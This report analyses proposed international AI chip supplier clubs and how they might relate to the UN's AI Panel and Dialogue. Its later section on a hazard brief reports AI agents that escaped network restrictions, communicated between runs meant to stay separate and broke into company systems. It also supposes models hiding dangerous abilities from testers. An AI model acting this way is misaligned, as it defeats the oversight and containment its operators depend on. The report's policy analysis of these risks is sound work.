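O'Keefe writes that the club could at first look much like a modern COCOM, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their exports to communist countries from 1950 to 1994. A member government generally needed the others' unanimous consent to sell the Soviet bloc anything on COCOM's common lists. That was stricter than the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members each decide on their own licences. Even so, in the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary secretly sold the Soviet Union machine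 tools that could make quieter submarine propellers.

COCOM is a useful model for coordination among suppliers, but a poor one for dealing with buyers. Its members wanted to keep technology from the Soviet Union, which could not earn access by adopting safer policies. Chips for Peace would be open to most states that accept its terms. But if the club started as an export-control committee, it would refuse chips to buyers before it offered them any benefits, perhaps years before. That would make it hard to follow O'Keefe's own advice that countries due to receive benefits should help shape the whole package from the beginning.

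As benefits for members, O'Keefe suggests subsidised access to AI models, dedicated computing capacity, training or cash, and wants the offer to be generous enough to compete with technological aid from China. But a country that received chips could leave the club and keep them. Renting computing time to members would reduce this risk, since the club could cut off the service, but many governments want their own data centres because they fear that foreigners might cut them off.

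### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed dividing international AI governance between two institutions, as governments did for nuclear energy. An International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.

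This design would add an inspectorate, the lack of which is the largest gap in the comparison between chips and uranium. Belfield would build the agency gradually from the government institutes that already test AI models. At first its staff would only compare what companies publish with what they promised. Later they could monitor data centres remotely, and eventually they might visit them. However, Belfield notes that the IAEA needed thirteen years to agree on its standard rules for inspections.

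Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is the most likely version, because of the rivalry between the US and China, China's objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. As suppliers, the agreement would need only the five places that dominate chip production. A buyer country would need domestic rules that met the agency's standards and a system for tracking its advanced chips. A country that failed to meet these requirements would lose access only until it complied.

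The agreement would also give suppliers ways to check on chips after the sale. A registry could begin with reports from just six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, the last registered holder would have to answer for it. Later chips could have controls built in:

- **Location checks.** A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so moving a chip 7,000 kilometres farther away adds at least 70 milliseconds to the round trip. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive faster than the signal can travel.
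- **Networking limits.** The supplier restricts how fast chips can exchange data, so the buyer cannot easily join thousands of them to train a large model.
- **Renewable permission.** The chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a signed code from the supplier or another authorised party.

The first of these is closest to use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in, partly by measuring such delays. A club would have to make installing it compulsory.

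Belfield acknowledged that critics could call the agreement unfair, as they do the NPT, because it would divide countries into those that may have a powerful technology and those that may not. Large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. Belfield answered the charge that it would antagonise China by arguing that American controls already cut China off completely, while the agreement would at least offer a way to regain access. This argument is weaker now that approved Chinese customers can buy NVIDIA's H200, because the agreement could take that access away.

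### Certifying countries instead of companies

An earlier design relied less on chips. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whether a country had adopted minimum safety rules and could enforce them. Participating states would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. A ban on selling chips to those countries would be optional, and certification would not give a country an automatic right to buy them.

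In one version of the standard, a country would have to license three groups:

- developers of models that need more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train
- companies that train models above a set amount of computing
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms

National regulators would inspect the companies, and the new organisation would evaluate the regulators, much as FATF evaluates governments. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement partly to protect trade secrets, since foreign inspectors inside a leading AI company might learn how to copy its models. A country without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

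Aviation already works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards but does not close any country's airspace. The US aviation regulator assesses whether other countries meet the standards and can bar the airlines of those that do not. China recognises foreign pilots' licences only if they meet the UN agency's minimum. National governments thus enforce a universal body's rules by controlling access to their own markets.

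Trager and colleagues suggest making such trade restrictions a condition of certification. Every certified country would write them into its law in advance, so punishing a violator would not require a new political decision. Governments would have to act together to stop the punishment. But the system could unravel if a few large markets left.

Import bans would also be harder to enforce for AI than for aircraft. An aeroplane has to land at an airport, but a company can download a foreign model or use it over the internet without going through customs. Trager and colleagues accept that software is difficult to control and that export rules would have to evolve. Openly downloadable Chinese models make enforcement even harder, because a product from a certified country may contain one without the buyer knowing.

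A certifier would also have to assess very different laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that these jurisdictions regulate similar subjects in different ways. Only the European Union and South Korea define the models they cover by a property of the model and add a numerical trigger. Most others use a written description or name the kind of content a model produces, and some rely on rules for a single sector such as finance. At most two of the twenty would pass if certifiers looked for a compute limit in the text of the law, so certifiers would have to judge results instead, such as whether regulators know about every large training run on their territory. Judging results takes more expertise and leaves more room for political argument.

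### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping everyone from building more powerful models, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to do it safely, whereas the other designs would let certified countries continue under supervision. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

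The draft has fifteen articles. Its central rule depends on how much computation a developer uses to train a model:

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exceptions such as self-driving cars and medical technology |

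The upper limit is already below the amount of compute used to train some well-known models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. This size limit follows from the training limits. Under favourable conditions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so a secret cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

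An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and a technical body would track every AI chip from the factory to its data centre. Members could normally buy chips from one another. Each transfer of chipmaking machines would need the Council's approval, because a country could use them to produce chips for years after leaving the agreement. Sales of chips or machines to non-members would face a presumption of denial, though non-members could rent monitored chips in member states.

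Besides denying chips to a non-member that tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project by cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members could agree not to retaliate against one another, but their agreement could not remove a non-member's rights under the Charter. A strike without the Security Council's authorisation would therefore put the club in direct conflict with the UN.

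The arrangement also differs from a club of today's suppliers because China would share control of it, while the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have no seat on the first Council. Scher and colleagues expect that states with leverage over AI development might join later. For Taiwan, they suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is outside the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. It could likewise declare itself bound by the AI agreement's principles and admit inspectors without signing the agreement. This is more practical than leaving Taiwan's chips out of the system.

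Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this. They propose starting with smaller steps, such as advance notice of large training runs and confidential exchanges about data centres.

### What the designs leave to the UN

| Design | Published | Who would set the standards | Role for a universal body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | August 2023 | A new AI organisation | UN bodies help build consensus, all UN states give input, and the organisation might itself join the UN system |
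| Chips for Peace | July 2024 | A new intergovernmental organisation | None stated |
| Secure Chips Agreement | September 2024 | An International AI Agency | The UN probably takes over part of the scientific reporting |
| Agreement on superintelligence | November 2025 | The Executive Council and its technical body | Members can appeal to the Security Council before using force |

The first three designs predate resolution 79/325, so they don't show what role the Panel or the Dialogue would have. The fourth came out three months after the resolution, but its articles give neither body a task.

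Trager and colleagues left the link to the UN open because the interests of the Security Council's permanent members diverge more on AI than they did on nuclear weapons. The permanent members all wanted to prevent other countries from getting nuclear weapons, which made the IAEA easier to govern. Trager and colleagues therefore also considered an independent non-profit and a partnership between governments and companies.

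The plan that covers only civilian AI fits the UN bodies' non-military mandate best. The superintelligence agreement fits worst, because its inspectors would have to make sure that military data centres were not training prohibited models.

### Does denying chips buy compliance?

Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement both depend on governments accepting safety rules to keep getting chips. This incentive fails if a government can get enough computing power elsewhere or do without it.

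**Smuggling.** In 2024 Belfield described chip diversion as relatively small. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced a case against a network that had allegedly exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips.

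Defenders reply that the largest training runs need so many chips that random audits would probably expose their diversion. This is plausible for the very largest projects, but DeepSeek reported training V3 on only 2,048 NVIDIA chips, about 1.5% of the think tank's median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. Smuggling on that scale could easily supply one developer who wanted to avoid a safety test, though not a whole national industry.

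**Chinese production.** Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations projected in December 2025 that Huawei's output, measured in total computing power, would equal about 5% of NVIDIA's in 2025 and 2% in 2027, because NVIDIA was growing faster.

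These figures support Belfield's view that Chinese self-sufficiency was still years away, but they are forecasts made in 2025, before another year of Chinese investment. China can direct scarce domestic chips to its most important projects, but Brazil or Indonesia cannot count on buying them while Chinese companies want more chips than Huawei can make. O'Keefe concedes that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the club unless China joined it.

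**Algorithmic efficiency.** Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates a factor of about six.

If algorithmic progress divides the compute needed to train a given model by *g* each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁴ ÷ *gᵗ* after *t* years. The requirement would fall to 10²² FLOP, a level at which the superintelligence agreement requires no approval, after 4.2 years if *g* is three and after 2.6 years if it is six. After one year of progress, sixteen H100s that now need two years to train such a model could train an equally capable one in eight months if *g* is three, or in four months if it is six. This is why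 Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms as well as chips. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part of their plan to enforce.

Belfield's design has the same weakness. It assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever larger training runs, and Belfield warns that the case for the design would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly. Algorithms have improved that much, and in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that they were the main source of recent gains. Most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so regulators would have missed them if they had relied only on that threshold, which Belfield described as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

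Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies need it to run experiments and serve customers as well as to train models, so chips matter even when training becomes more efficient. A club could still slow a country's effort to catch up with the leading developers, but it could not keep any particular capability out of reach for long.

**Rented computing.** A company that cannot import chips can use them over the internet. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 of NVIDIA's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, apparently without breaking American law. The US House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would bring such remote access under export controls.

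A safety club may find rented chips easier to control than smuggled ones, because a data centre's owner can see how much computing a customer uses and can end the service, while the supplier of a smuggled chip has lost control of it. O'Keefe would extend export controls to large amounts of cloud computing, and Trager and colleagues would make data centres report customers who train powerful models. Both proposals depend on the country that hosts the data centre, so a club would need the cooperation of host countries such as Indonesia as much as that of chip makers such as Taiwan.

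Belfield argues that stockpiling is less of a threat because chips become outdated quickly. The market's growth supports this. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If the world's total stock grows at the same pace, a country that buys no chips would have its share halved in nine months.

There is less evidence that access to chips changes behaviour. The best example is G42 of the United Arab Emirates, whose chief executive told the Financial Times in December 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware to protect its ties with American partners. The US government later approved the company's large purchase of NVIDIA chips. In China, by contrast, regulators reportedly told large technology companies in September 2025 to stop buying a chip that NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. An offer of chips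 gives little leverage over a government that would rather build up its own chipmakers.

G42's concession was also about security, which costs a company less than delaying or withdrawing a profitable model. No supplier government is known to have offered chips in exchange for AI safety tests. The evidence suggests that, for at least the next few years, a club could influence countries that want many new chips and have no other supplier. It would have much less influence over China, and little over a small developer that needs only a few thousand chips.

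### Buyers that pool their computing power

Buyers can respond to the suppliers' power by pooling their money, and the European Union has gone furthest in doing so. Its members already share supercomputers, and in November 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, for about €30 billion. The Commission originally planned for each to hold about 100,000 advanced chips.

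African governments have similar aims but much less money. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, they called for a $60 billion African AI fund. Cassava Technologies, an African company, has announced a data centre in South Africa and wants to build others in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. France's national AI commission has proposed an international "1% AI" mechanism to help pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, according to Belfield.

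These projects make buyers less dependent on foreign cloud companies but no less dependent on chip suppliers. Europe's most powerful shared supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, contains about 24,000 NVIDIA processors, and Cassava's data centre also uses NVIDIA chips. If the US government refused an export licence, joint ownership would not give the buyers substitute chips.

Belfield describes a more ambitious alternative in which American allies would build a joint AI project without the United States. They could combine Dutch chipmaking machines, East Asian chip factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Unlike the African projects, this coalition would control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Belfield considers it a second-best option because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military protection. But he thinks even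 a partly credible threat to build it would help allies bargain for a place in an American-led project.

Pooling could still improve the terms for ordinary buyers. Seven European centres with 100,000 chips each would together be a customer that NVIDIA would not want to lose, and governments can ask for guaranteed deliveries more effectively together than alone. Pooling could also make safety conditions easier to check, because a club could inspect a few large centres, each answerable to several governments, far more easily than thousands of private buyers and resellers. Governments that share a centre could therefore offer suppliers regular inspections in return for a long-term promise of chips.

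## Implementing arm, rival or separate layer: the three relations compared

The four questions about authority, conflict, reporting and membership have different answers for each of the seven existing groups.

| Group, with the wider body beside it | Where does its authority come from? | Whose rule prevails in a conflict? | Who reports to whom? | Who belongs to both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee (NPT) | Members' export laws, applying Article III.2 | The treaty's, since the list only interprets it | The IAEA circulates the list | All 39 members |
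| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NPT) | Members' export laws, with Article III.2 as a legal minimum | The club's over the conference's 1995 decision; the treaty's on Article III.2 | The chair briefs NPT conferences | 48 governments |
| Australia Group (chemical and biological conventions) | Members' export laws | Disputed; members keep their controls | Treaty officials brief the club | All 42 member countries |
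| Kimberley Process (UN) | Participants' laws, after a request from the General Assembly | No direct clash so far | The chair reports to the Assembly | 60 participants, representing 86 countries |
| FATF (UN) | Members' laws and their weight in world finance | Little conflict | FATF has no duty to report to the UN | 39 members in 2022, plus regional bodies |
| Pax Silica (UN Panel and Dialogue) | Members' laws, above all American export law | Untested | No reporting either way | All signatory states; Taiwan is outside the UN |
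| WAICO (UN Panel and Dialogue) | A founding treaty, probably not yet in force in mid-November 2026 | Untested | No known duty to report | All 38 founding members |

No universal body has a recognised right to direct any of the seven. Six of them are based on their members' own laws, so a UN vote could embarrass them but not close them down. WAICO will be based on a treaty among its members, which gives the UN no more control over it.

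The groups differ most in the legal or political basis they started from. The Zangger Committee had a sentence of treaty law to interpret, and the founders of the Kimberley Process had a request from the General Assembly. The Australia Group had only general duties, and its members and critics still disagree about whether those duties justify the group. Legal force also mattered. In 2008 the nuclear suppliers set aside a political decision of the NPT conference but kept to the treaty article.

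Agreement on the goal probably explains at least as much. Almost every government wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, the trade in rebels' diamonds and the financing of terrorism, so UN bodies could support a club that worked on the same problem. Chip suppliers mainly want to protect their security, while most UN members want more computing power. The table also leaves out clubs that collapsed for lack of wider support, so it may understate how much a club needs the UN.

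### An implementing arm needs a norm

A licensing officer can implement a norm only if it is precise enough to apply to a shipment. Article III.2 of the NPT became precise enough once suppliers wrote the trigger list. UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 contains nothing comparable. It names safe AI as a subject for discussion but does not state what any government must do about it.

The common understandings of 2027 may not fill the gap either. Governments are supposed to agree on "priority areas", and they could easily agree that the largest AI models are a priority without agreeing on what the developers of those models must do.

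A chip club could make more use of the common framework for testing the most advanced models proposed in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). The framework would be one of six annexes to a roadmap that the first two Dialogues would produce, and it would contain shared risk categories and thresholds above which developers must disclose information. If governments adopted it, suppliers could require a buyer's regulator to enforce it. But Camelli and de Mooij also describe the Dialogue as a non-negotiating format, and the Geneva meeting produced only four broad areas of convergence, so governments are unlikely to agree on thresholds by September 2027.

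An implementing arm would also have to accept the UN's right to direct it, which the United States refuses to do, and it would need somewhere to report. The Assembly has arranged to hear from the Panel's Co-Chairs up to twice a year, in a discussion open to all member states, but has not set aside time for a group of suppliers. It could do so in a new resolution, as it did for the diamond scheme.

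### A separate layer needs a division of tasks

The Panel already assesses research and leaves decisions to governments, as this arrangement requires. The club would decide what buyers must do to obtain chips. The arrangement still lacks an agreement that each will keep to its own task.

That agreement could be modest. The club could declare in its founding text that it will use the Panel's findings as evidence on civilian risks but decide on licences itself. UN members could note in the common understandings that export licensing remains a national matter. Buyers would want something in return for that statement, but the arrangement could work without the statement. The Australia Group has operated beside the chemical weapons inspectors for decades, although many treaty members never accepted its role.

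But one task, setting limits, falls between the two halves. The Panel can report that a hazard exists and how strong the evidence is, but a licensing officer needs a limit, such as a size of training run above which the buyer must arrange an independent test. Choosing that limit means deciding how much risk is acceptable, which is neither science nor customs work. If the club chooses alone, it makes safety policy for countries that have no seat in it, and they may reasonably see it as a rival to the UN bodies.

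### Rivalry can arise by default

A chip club could become a rival to the UN bodies even if nobody proposes one. Suppose the club hires its own scientists because the Panel is not allowed to study military risks. Many dangerous abilities have both military and civilian uses, so the club's scientists soon assess the same models as the Panel and publish different conclusions. Meanwhile, buyer governments add a right of access to computing power to the common understandings. A hospital group that wants to buy chips would then have the support of a UN text but still have to meet the club's conditions.

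Each of these steps is reasonable by itself, so rivalry is the easiest of the three relations to reach. It can arise without anyone intending it, unlike the contested multilateralism that Morse and Keohane described, in which dissatisfied governments challenge an institution on purpose. To avoid rivalry, the club and the UN would have to keep checking whether they had begun to do the same job, and neither has assigned anyone to do this.

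### A hazard brief in early 2027, step by step

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has already published one brief about a serious hazard, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (21 September 2026). It concerned AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing in cybersecurity. According to the brief, the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel gave no probability for a severe loss of control and made no recommendations, but it reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments.

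The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, raised the possibility that countries will have to treat safe AI as part of their collective security instead of leaving it to companies alone. The Panel could raise this without permission because the UN does not review or approve its findings.

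Critics responded within about two weeks. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel had treated poor security and oversight at a company as a technical fault in a model. They questioned why it had chosen this incident, objected to language that attributed human motives to agents, and thought legal liability for companies deserved more attention. They also faulted the Panel for being opaque.

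Suppose that in February 2027 the Panel publishes a second hazard brief, on very large civilian training runs. It finds that models trained with more than a certain amount of computation often hide dangerous abilities from testers. Suppose too that the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have formed a supplier club, and that Taiwan applies the same terms under its own law. A company in a buyer country has asked to import 50,000 advanced chips for a civilian data centre large enough for such a training run.

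The Panel can publish the February brief on its own initiative, and its Co-Chairs can discuss it with the General Assembly. They cannot tell suppliers to hold back the chips, and no government has to respond. The brief does not cover runs in military data centres.

At the Dialogue in May, the Panel presents its annual report, which may include the brief. Buyers are likely to point out that most such runs take place in the United States, which has most of the known computing power. A condition on chip exports would not affect those runs. The club could answer this strong objection only if its members imposed the same tests at home. The Co-Chairs' summary is not binding, but during the consultations governments might agree on a sentence such as "states should require independent tests before very large training runs".

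At the Compact review in September, governments consider the common understandings, and the Assembly could repeat the sentence in a resolution. The resolution would be a recommendation, which states have no legal duty to follow. The Assembly may also decide then whether to continue the Panel, which would give any government that disliked the brief a chance to retaliate.

**The licence.** What happens to the 50,000 chips depends on how the club relates to the UN.

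| | Implementing arm | Separate layer | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the condition | The sentence agreed at the UN | The club's own rule, with the brief as evidence | The club's own rule and its own risk assessment |
| Earliest likely decision | October 2027 | March 2027 | At any time |
| Who must comply | The buyer, and the suppliers that accepted the UN norm | The buyer | The buyer, who may cite UN texts against the rule |
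| What the UN hears afterwards | How the club applied the sentence | Whatever the club chooses to share | Nothing |
| Effect of the non-military limit | No UN norm for military runs | No effect on the licence, but no Panel evidence on military runs | None |
| Effect of one supplier's refusal | Can block the UN text and then the club's rule | Can block the club's rule, but others may act alone | Can block the club's rule, but others may act alone |

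Waiting for the UN would take eight months in this example. If the computing power that chip makers sell each quarter keeps doubling about every nine months, they would be selling roughly 85% more of it in October than in February. The Panel recognises the general problem, warning that by the time evidence is clear, "it may be too late to act on ..." (as quoted in Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

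Acting in March has a drawback too. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the Panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. A club that acted on a brief within weeks could deny chips to a harmless project because of a finding that later proved wrong. It could reduce that risk by making its condition temporary and reviewing it after the annual report.

The non-military limit is a problem for a club that acts as an implementing arm. Suppose the buyer country's defence ministry rents a fifth of the data centre. The UN sentence covers only the civilian part, but the same chips can switch between civilian and military work within a day. If the club had only the UN norm, a developer could escape the test by calling its run military. The club would therefore need its own rule for military use, so it could never be purely an implementing arm.

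How much one supplier's refusal matters depends on what it sells. ASML's machines go to chip factories and Korean memory goes to packaging plants, whereas the finished processor goes to the data centre. Export law in the United States and Taiwan can therefore reach the buyer most directly. If the club decided by consensus, the Netherlands could block a common rule, but Washington could still impose the condition alone. If Washington refused, the others would probably have to give up, because Taiwan would be reluctant to impose terms on American chip designers' customers against American wishes.

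South Korea would be in an awkward position throughout, because its ambassador would be helping governments agree on the UN sentence while its officials were deciding whether the club should apply it.

### Orchestration: how a weak body can influence a strong one

The UN bodies cannot command a chip club, but they may still be able to influence it through orchestration. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) defines orchestration as enlisting a third party's voluntary help to pursue a shared goal. The alternative is delegation, in which a principal gives an agent authority and can take it away. The NPT's members, for example, delegated inspections to the IAEA. No UN body could delegate export licensing to a chip club, because none has that authority.

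In orchestration, the orchestrator starts by looking for an intermediary that already wants roughly the same thing. It then offers support, which may be material, such as money or staff, or may be guidance, formal approval or political endorsement. This support makes the intermediary more effective with the people it is trying to influence. The orchestrator gains some influence over the intermediary because it can attach conditions to its support, but it cannot force the intermediary to do anything. *Orchestration* (2015) describes the method as one that international organisations use widely, though scholars have rarely identified it as such.

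The World Health Organization used orchestration to learn about disease outbreaks. Some governments wanted to remain the only source of reports about outbreaks on their territory, but the organisation worked with new internet-based networks that spread the information anyway. By the time governments noticed, the networks had proved useful against the SARS epidemic of 2003, and the governments then approved the arrangement. Abbott and colleagues argue that orchestration often attracts less opposition than delegation because it does not usually need advance approval from everyone who might object.

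For chips, the UN would be the orchestrator, the club would be the intermediary, and the buyers and their AI developers would be the targets. The UN has almost no money to offer, but the club might want the Panel's evidence, which suppliers did not write themselves, and the General Assembly's ability to make a condition of supply look less like American trade policy. The Assembly could endorse published conditions that met certain standards, and withdraw its endorsement if the club ignored them. The Panel should not endorse conditions, since its reports must be non-prescriptive.

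Orchestration may not work well here because it depends on shared goals, and a club that cares mainly about military rivals may have little interest in civilian safety. Abbott and colleagues expect the usual problem to be a willing intermediary that is too weak to help, whereas a chip club would be very capable but might not be willing. The UN also could not look for a better partner, because there are no other suppliers to form a second club.

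Support can also make an intermediary less cooperative. After 1992, European governments helped their banks grow into national champions. The banks then depended less on their home markets, and many later lobbied for European rather than national oversight. A chip club might likewise seek the Assembly's endorsement in its first years and lose interest once buyers accepted its rules.

If the UN endorsed a club that did nothing for safety, it would be pretending to govern when nothing was happening, which Abbott and colleagues call "bluewashing", after the UN's colour. The risk is lower if the endorsement names specific conditions and expires unless the Assembly renews it. An expiry date would work better than a threat to withdraw support, because suppliers and their allies would have to win a vote to keep the endorsement, whereas they could stop a withdrawal by preventing a vote.

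### What a small club gains

In *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, Falkner (2015) examined proposals for clubs of countries that would cut emissions together. Supporters expected easier bargaining, members-only benefits, and greater legitimacy in the eyes of powerful states. Falkner was sceptical about all three, but part of his assessment changes for chips because they differ from the climate.

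Small groups bargain more easily because they have fewer interests to reconcile and can talk in private. The GATT began with 23 countries and held five rounds of trade talks in its first twenty years. But its members all expected to gain from freer trade, while large emitters in climate talks mostly bargain over who bears the costs. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, a small group of leaders produced a text after two weeks of deadlock, partly by avoiding the question of who would cut how much.

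Few states supply chips, which makes agreement easier, and in January 2023 three of them coordinated restrictions that they wanted for security reasons. Safety conditions would be harder to agree on because the states' own companies would lose sales, and the losses would be uneven. Even a small group might therefore agree only on a vague text.

A chip club's greatest advantage over a climate club is in the benefits it can reserve for members. Every country benefits from a stable climate, including those that do nothing, so a climate club has to withhold something else. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a tariff on imports from non-members and calculated that 2% would be enough. A chip club doesn't need such a tariff because its members already control a product that other countries want.

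Falkner's doubts about penalties still apply. Outsiders may fight a penalty instead of joining the club, as the United States, China and India did when the European Union tried to charge foreign airlines for their emissions. China could respond to a chip club with its controls on minerals. Most small climate groups also failed to build a full system for checking their members, and a chip club would have to check its buyers as well as its members.

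Legitimacy can come from fair procedure or from good results. A universal body does well on procedure because everyone has a voice, but it loses legitimacy if it achieves nothing. The political scientist Robyn Eckersley proposed combining the two in a Climate Council of between eight and 23 members, made up of "the most capable, the most responsible and the most vulnerable". They would negotiate an agreement and then ask all members of the UN climate convention to approve it. A similar council for chips could include the supplier states, the countries with the largest AI developers, and several buyers with little capacity to protect themselves.

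Falkner objected to the Climate Council first because including the most vulnerable countries would bring the UN's divisions into the smaller group, and second because the great powers mainly wanted the freedom to set their own targets, which a reserved seat would not give them. The second objection applies closely to the United States and AI, since Washington can already decide who gets American chips and would gain nothing from a privileged place in a council linked to the UN.

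Falkner concluded that clubs work best among countries whose interests already match, and that they cannot win over reluctant great powers. His pessimism about incentives applies less well to chips, because suppliers can easily withhold them, but he seems right about great powers, both for the clubs he studied and for a chip club.

### Legitimacy or speed?

Supporters of a link to the UN point out that other AI initiatives leave out many countries. Camelli and de Mooij report that 118 countries have no part in existing international initiatives on AI governance, and that more than 150 have no computing centres for AI. They argue that if clubs write the rules, the rules will reflect the power of a few states and companies. They accept that groups such as the G7 can move faster on technical standards. But a condition that the UN had approved would be harder for buyers to dismiss as a tool of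 American policy.

The nuclear trigger lists kept working while the NPT conferences were deadlocked. This is a good answer to opponents of close links, who worry that the UN's AI process could stall in the same way. UN members could likewise agree once on a general norm, such as independent testing of the most capable models, and leave the club to update the numerical thresholds. Licensing could then continue even if the UN process later deadlocked. The drawback is that the club would make most of the decisions that matter to buyers.

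The danger to the Panel is harder to answer. Its reports currently have no direct consequences, so governments have limited reason to fight over each sentence. If a country could lose access to chips because of a finding, it would have strong reason to attack the finding and try to get friendlier experts appointed. The Council on Foreign Relations points to the IPCC, where getting governments to approve reports has become harder as climate change has become more political. The AI Panel has no such approval procedure, but governments can contest its renewal and its appointments, as the United States did even when its findings had no direct consequences.

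This is the best argument against making the club an implementing arm of the UN bodies. The risk is greatest if a Panel finding automatically triggers a refusal. It is smaller if the club has to make its own decision and publish its reasons, because buyers can then direct their anger at the suppliers.

Those who favour a separate club value its speed. Suppliers could respond to a hazard within weeks, without needing the consent of governments that want chips on any terms, and would also be free to consider military risks.

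But a club that issues a rule quickly still has to get people to obey it. That requires inspecting data centres, tracking chips through customs and noticing when a customer starts an enormous training run. Much of this work falls to officials in buyer countries and in transit states such as Malaysia. They have little reason to do it well for a club that ignores them, and suppliers cannot station enough inspectors abroad to replace them. Legitimacy therefore matters partly for practical reasons, because a club that saved six months by excluding buyers could lose that time again in enforcement.

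Buyers can have a voice without the UN, however. The Kimberley Process includes importing countries as members, so they take part in its decisions. A vote on the suppliers' conditions, or even a right to comment before the suppliers adopt them, would be more useful to a buyer than a speech at the Dialogue. The evidence favours keeping the Panel's findings somewhat separate from licensing decisions and giving buyers a greater role in the club.

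### Low-cost links

A club and the UN bodies could connect in smaller ways without settling who is in charge. Four such links have some precedent, though what suppliers would have to do varies widely among them.

| Link | What suppliers give up | What buyers gain | Closest precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer seats | Some confidentiality | Early warning of new conditions and a chance to object | Treaty officials brief the Australia Group | Observers have no vote |
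| Published guidelines | Freedom to invent terms case by case | Knowledge of what they must do | The IAEA publishes the nuclear suppliers' guidelines | Buyers have no part in writing them |
| Yearly report to the Dialogue | Secrecy about refusals | Figures they can compare and question | The Kimberley chair reports to the General Assembly | The Dialogue cannot order changes |
| Guaranteed access for compliant buyers | Freedom to refuse | A reason to comply | The US diffusion rule of January 2025, repealed before most of it took effect | Suppliers will want security exceptions |

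**Published guidelines** are the easiest link to set up and the most useful first step, because the other links depend on them. Observers cannot comment on unwritten rules, and a buyer cannot prove compliance with them. The guidelines would need to state the test, who may carry it out, and how long a decision should take. Publishing them would also limit demands unrelated to safety, such as the foreign investment requirement that American officials considered in early 2026.

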